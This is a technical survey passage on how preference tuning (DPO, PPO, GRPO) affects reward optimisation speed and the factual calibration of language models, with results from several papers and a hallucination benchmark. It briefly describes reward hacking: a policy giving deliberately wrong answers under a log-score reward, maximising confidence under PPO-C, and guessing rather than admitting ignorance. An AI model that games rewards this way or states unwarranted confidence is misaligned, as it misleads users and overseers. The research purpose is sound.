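A policy can learn very slowly even from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, because the policy's gradient shrinks with the variance of the reward. The proof shows that the gradient can't recover quickly.

In the three-response example, the variance under the reference policy is 1.33 with the original rewards, 0.97 with the cap and 0.33 with halved rewards. The bound on training time rises by 11% with the cap and by 59% with halving. The cap has a small effect on the bound because it changes the reward of only one response, which the reference policy rarely gives. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 also narrows the gap between the ordinary and the good response, and it raises the bound by 39%.

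Razin and his co-authors tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the differences in the true reward while keeping its ranking. They normalized all the rewards to the same scale, so uniform shrinkage couldn't affect the results.

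The compressed reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models. It raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first few epochs, one of the trained models worked better than the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. Across all the rewards, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy, measured on both kinds of response, had the highest correlation, 0.94.

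These results describe how fast the policy learns early in training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could start to fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence. High variance does not help if the reward is wrong. In a second experiment using public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in true reward.

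Razin and colleagues compressed a reward directly rather than training on soft labels, so it is unknown how much label smoothing slows optimization. A developer who smooths labels may have to train longer or lower β to get the same improvement. Lowering β also restores some of the exploit's advantage, as in the three-response example.

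## Overconfidence of the tuned model in its own answers

A policy trained with a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly can still be far too confident in its factual answers, because a preference probability measures how often people prefer a response, not how often the response is correct.

Suppose a policy faces many questions with two possible answers, and nothing in a question tells it whether its favoured answer is right. It gives that answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so it starts out calibrated. Raters compare the two answers and always choose the right one. The favoured answer wins 70% of the comparisons, and DPO learns a preference probability of 0.7, which is exactly correct. But fitting that preference multiplies the policy's odds by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), on top of the odds it already had. If the favoured answer is right with probability a, the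 policy's odds on it end at

(a / (1 − a))^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 0.1, the trained policy gives its favoured answer a probability of 99.99%, but that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Training has in effect counted the same evidence eleven times, once in the starting policy and ten times through the margin. Reinforcement learning against a perfectly fitted reward model has the same optimum.

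### Reward models and stated confidence

A reward model also scores the confidence that a response states in words or numbers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this stated confidence affects the reward. They took the response pairs in RewardBench, added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and appended a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The table gives results for ArmoRM, the reward model Razin and colleagues used as their true reward, and for the implicit reward of Tulu 2 7B, a model tuned with DPO.

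| Test | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs: prefers the better response | 92% | 75% |
| Better response has low confidence, worse one has high: prefers the better response | 41% | 64% |
| Same good response twice: prefers the high-confidence copy | 97% | 60% |
| Same bad response twice: prefers the high-confidence copy | 87% | 59% |

The last row is the most informative, since high confidence in a bad response should lower its score. ArmoRM is strongly biased toward high confidence, and the DPO model is mildly biased toward it. The test doesn't show where this bias comes from. Preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues note, so the reward models may be generalizing a bias toward assured wording to a format they rarely saw in training.

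Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each preference pair with high and low scores appended. The loss rewards high confidence on the winner and low confidence on the loser:

−log σ(r(w, high) − r(w, low)) − log σ(r(l, low) − r(l, high))

In the Llama reward model, this cut the preference for the confident copy of a bad response from 94% to 38%, and accuracy on the original pairs hardly changed.

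The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, computes the reward r̂ of what remains, and compares that with a running average Δ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy receives

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

High confidence therefore pays on an above-average response and costs on a below-average one.

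The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence, averaged over six question sets. The averages are calculated from the reported results with step-by-step reasoning.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 0.30 |

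The fairest comparison for PPO-M is with the third row, which uses the same prompts and an unmodified reward model. PPO-M and PPO-C both had lower error than that row in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompting style, and both kept most of PPO's gains on open-ended benchmarks.

The evidence that ordinary PPO causes overconfidence is weaker than Leng and colleagues suggest. They write that it worsens calibration, but the ECE fell in 13 of the 24 combinations, partly because accuracy rose. Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems went from 55% to 74%, and a model that always gives near-certain confidence scores becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. The distribution of those scores is clearer evidence of harm. They bunched at the top of the scale in models tuned with PPO or DPO, but varied more in the same models before tuning.

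The two remedies made the policies less overconfident on average but did little to improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve for this separation stayed between 0.49 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M terms to the DPO loss and called the result calibrated DPO (CDPO). It is easily confused with conservative DPO because of its abbreviation, but it uses hard labels throughout. Compared with ordinary DPO on the same extra data, it lowered the ECE in 10 of 12 tests, including from 0.35 to 0.19 on GSM8K with reasoning. The improvement came from a new kind of comparison, in which the two responses differ only in confidence.

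### Supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO compared

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) looked at token probabilities instead. For questions with fixed options, they divided the probability of the chosen option by the total probability of all the options. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways for 1,600 steps each, on data from the same seven tasks.

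| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The models differ more than the averages suggest. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the researchers sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. After DPO, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, although accuracy in those groups ranged from 62% to 98%. After supervised tuning, average confidence rose from 0.46 in the lowest group to nearly 1 in the highest, closely following accuracy.

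Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to what each loss fits. Supervised tuning fits the frequency of each answer in the data, so an answer that is right 60% of the time should end with a probability near 0.6. DPO fits only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, relative to the reference policy, and its loss does not tie either probability to a frequency.

The argument is sound for free text, where the probabilities of both responses can fall together, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's measurements. When confidence is calculated by dividing one option's probability by the total for all options, it depends only on the ratios between them, so raising or lowering them all by the same factor has no effect. The overconfidence must come from the size of the ratios, as in the two-answer example. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.05, which makes the exponent in that example's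 formula 21. A calibrated policy that was right 60% of the time would end up 99.98% confident if training reached the optimum.

Two features of the design limit the conclusions we can draw about preference tuning. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised tuning can repair an overconfident model, but it doesn't test whether DPO or GRPO would damage a calibrated one. Both lowered the ECE slightly, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. The DPO pairs also contained no human preferences. Each pair consisted of a correct answer and either a random wrong option or, for the open questions, an empty string. The results therefore concern the DPO loss and don't measure any effect that raters' tastes might add.

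### What softer preference labels could change

In the two-answer example, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the learned preference from 0.70 to 0.66. With β = 0.1, this lowers the policy's final confidence only from 99.99% to 99.94%. Even with ε = 0.4, the confidence is 92% for an answer that is right 70% of the time. Only ε = 0.5, which removes the preference entirely, would keep the confidence at its original 0.7. Raising β to 1 with hard labels lowers the confidence to 84%, which is better than any usual amount of smoothing achieves.

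By contrast, if every label is 0.9, geometric DPO is equivalent to DPO with β multiplied by 0.8, so it sharpens the policy further at the same nominal β. These calculations assume a policy trained to its optimum. In a short run, either loss would slow the sharpening somewhat.

Smoothing also doesn't remove labellers' preference for confident answers. In the earlier example, where raters choose the assured answer over the hedged one 80% of the time, ε = 0.1 lowers the learned preference to 74%. With β = 0.1, the odds of the assured version then rise by a factor of about 35,000 instead of about a million, so the policy sounds assured in both cases. Averaging the votes of more raters doesn't help, because they share the bias, and a reward model that supplies soft labels will pass on its own bias. Soft labels are good at absorbing random errors that differ from pair to pair, but this bias is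 consistent across pairs.

No published experiment seems to have measured factual calibration after conservative DPO. The main tests of geometric DPO measured win rates and how well each policy predicted preferences, rather than factual calibration. A direct test using Xie and colleagues' set-up would need only two more DPO runs, one with softened labels and one with a larger β.

### Training on the answers themselves

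Label smoothing has improved factual calibration when applied to the answer tokens, as it is to the class labels of image classifiers. Huang and colleagues studied smoothing during instruction tuning and found that models become overconfident at this stage, before any preference labels are applied. In one of their largest gains, smoothing lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma 2 2B tuned on the Tulu 3 data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

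This benefit probably would not survive preference tuning. The policy in the two-answer example starts out perfectly calibrated and ends up 99.99% confident, so a well-calibrated starting point offers little protection if β is small. This is a reason to repair calibration after tuning.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this overconfidence to what they call preference collapse, in which a policy favours the winner of a pair more strongly than people do. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one letter whether or not it is right. To correct this, they fine-tuned models on the correct letters for 3,000 questions, using hard targets. The table gives the ECE of three DPO-trained models on other questions from the same sources.

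| Model | After DPO | Temperature scaling | Tuning on smoothed answers | Tuning on hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 |

Calibration also improved on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, where the Olmo model's ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.023. The recalibrated models kept most of what DPO had achieved, winning 52%, 62% and 47% of comparisons against the original DPO models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

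Hard targets can restore calibration here because the model can't memorize every question in a short training run, so it has to average over similar questions, and the average of many hard labels is a frequency. The poor result for smoothed answers is harder to explain. It conflicts with the consistent gains Huang and colleagues reported, and the set-up of this baseline may be the cause.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a version on the text of the questions, with an added penalty on calibration error. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090. They explain this with a theory that perfect calibration becomes impossible above some level of accuracy. That claim seems too strong for ECE, since a model that is right 83% of the time could give every answer a confidence of 0.83 and have an ECE of zero.

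### Rewards that score stated confidence

Softening a preference label changes how strongly the policy learns a taste. A more direct approach is to reward the policy for stating its confidence accurately, which requires knowing whether the answer was right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy give an answer and a confidence q, and pay it

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A policy that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 by saying 70% and 0.40 by claiming certainty. Since p² rises with p, giving the likeliest answer also pays.

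Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score would let the policy hack the reward by giving deliberately wrong answers. An honest 50% guess would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0. PPO-C has a different weakness because its reward is linear in s. A policy that expects to beat the running average, even slightly, does best by stating full confidence.

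Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
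| Correctness and stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward alone stated confidence that was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking it to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from changing the reward. The model trained with the changed reward still had a high ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

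This is the strongest calibration result of the methods described here, but it applies only where someone can check the answer. Most preference data concern advice, tone or style, so they have no c to put into the formula. The experiment also shows that overconfidence doesn't require preference labels, since the correctness reward worsened calibration on the other datasets even though no rater had compared any responses.

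### How often deployed models guess

Language models differ greatly in how readily they attempt questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions that penalizes a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly that it nevertheless attempted. When the firm introduced the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer to a difficult question than a correct one.

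The rate can change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on the benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, for a model with a billion parameters, which presumably declines to answer almost every time it doesn't know the answer.

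These figures can't show that preference tuning causes guessing, because the models differ in size, data and every stage of training. The test also records whether a model answers, not how sure it claims to be. Rewards for correctness are at least as plausible a cause of guessing. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0.
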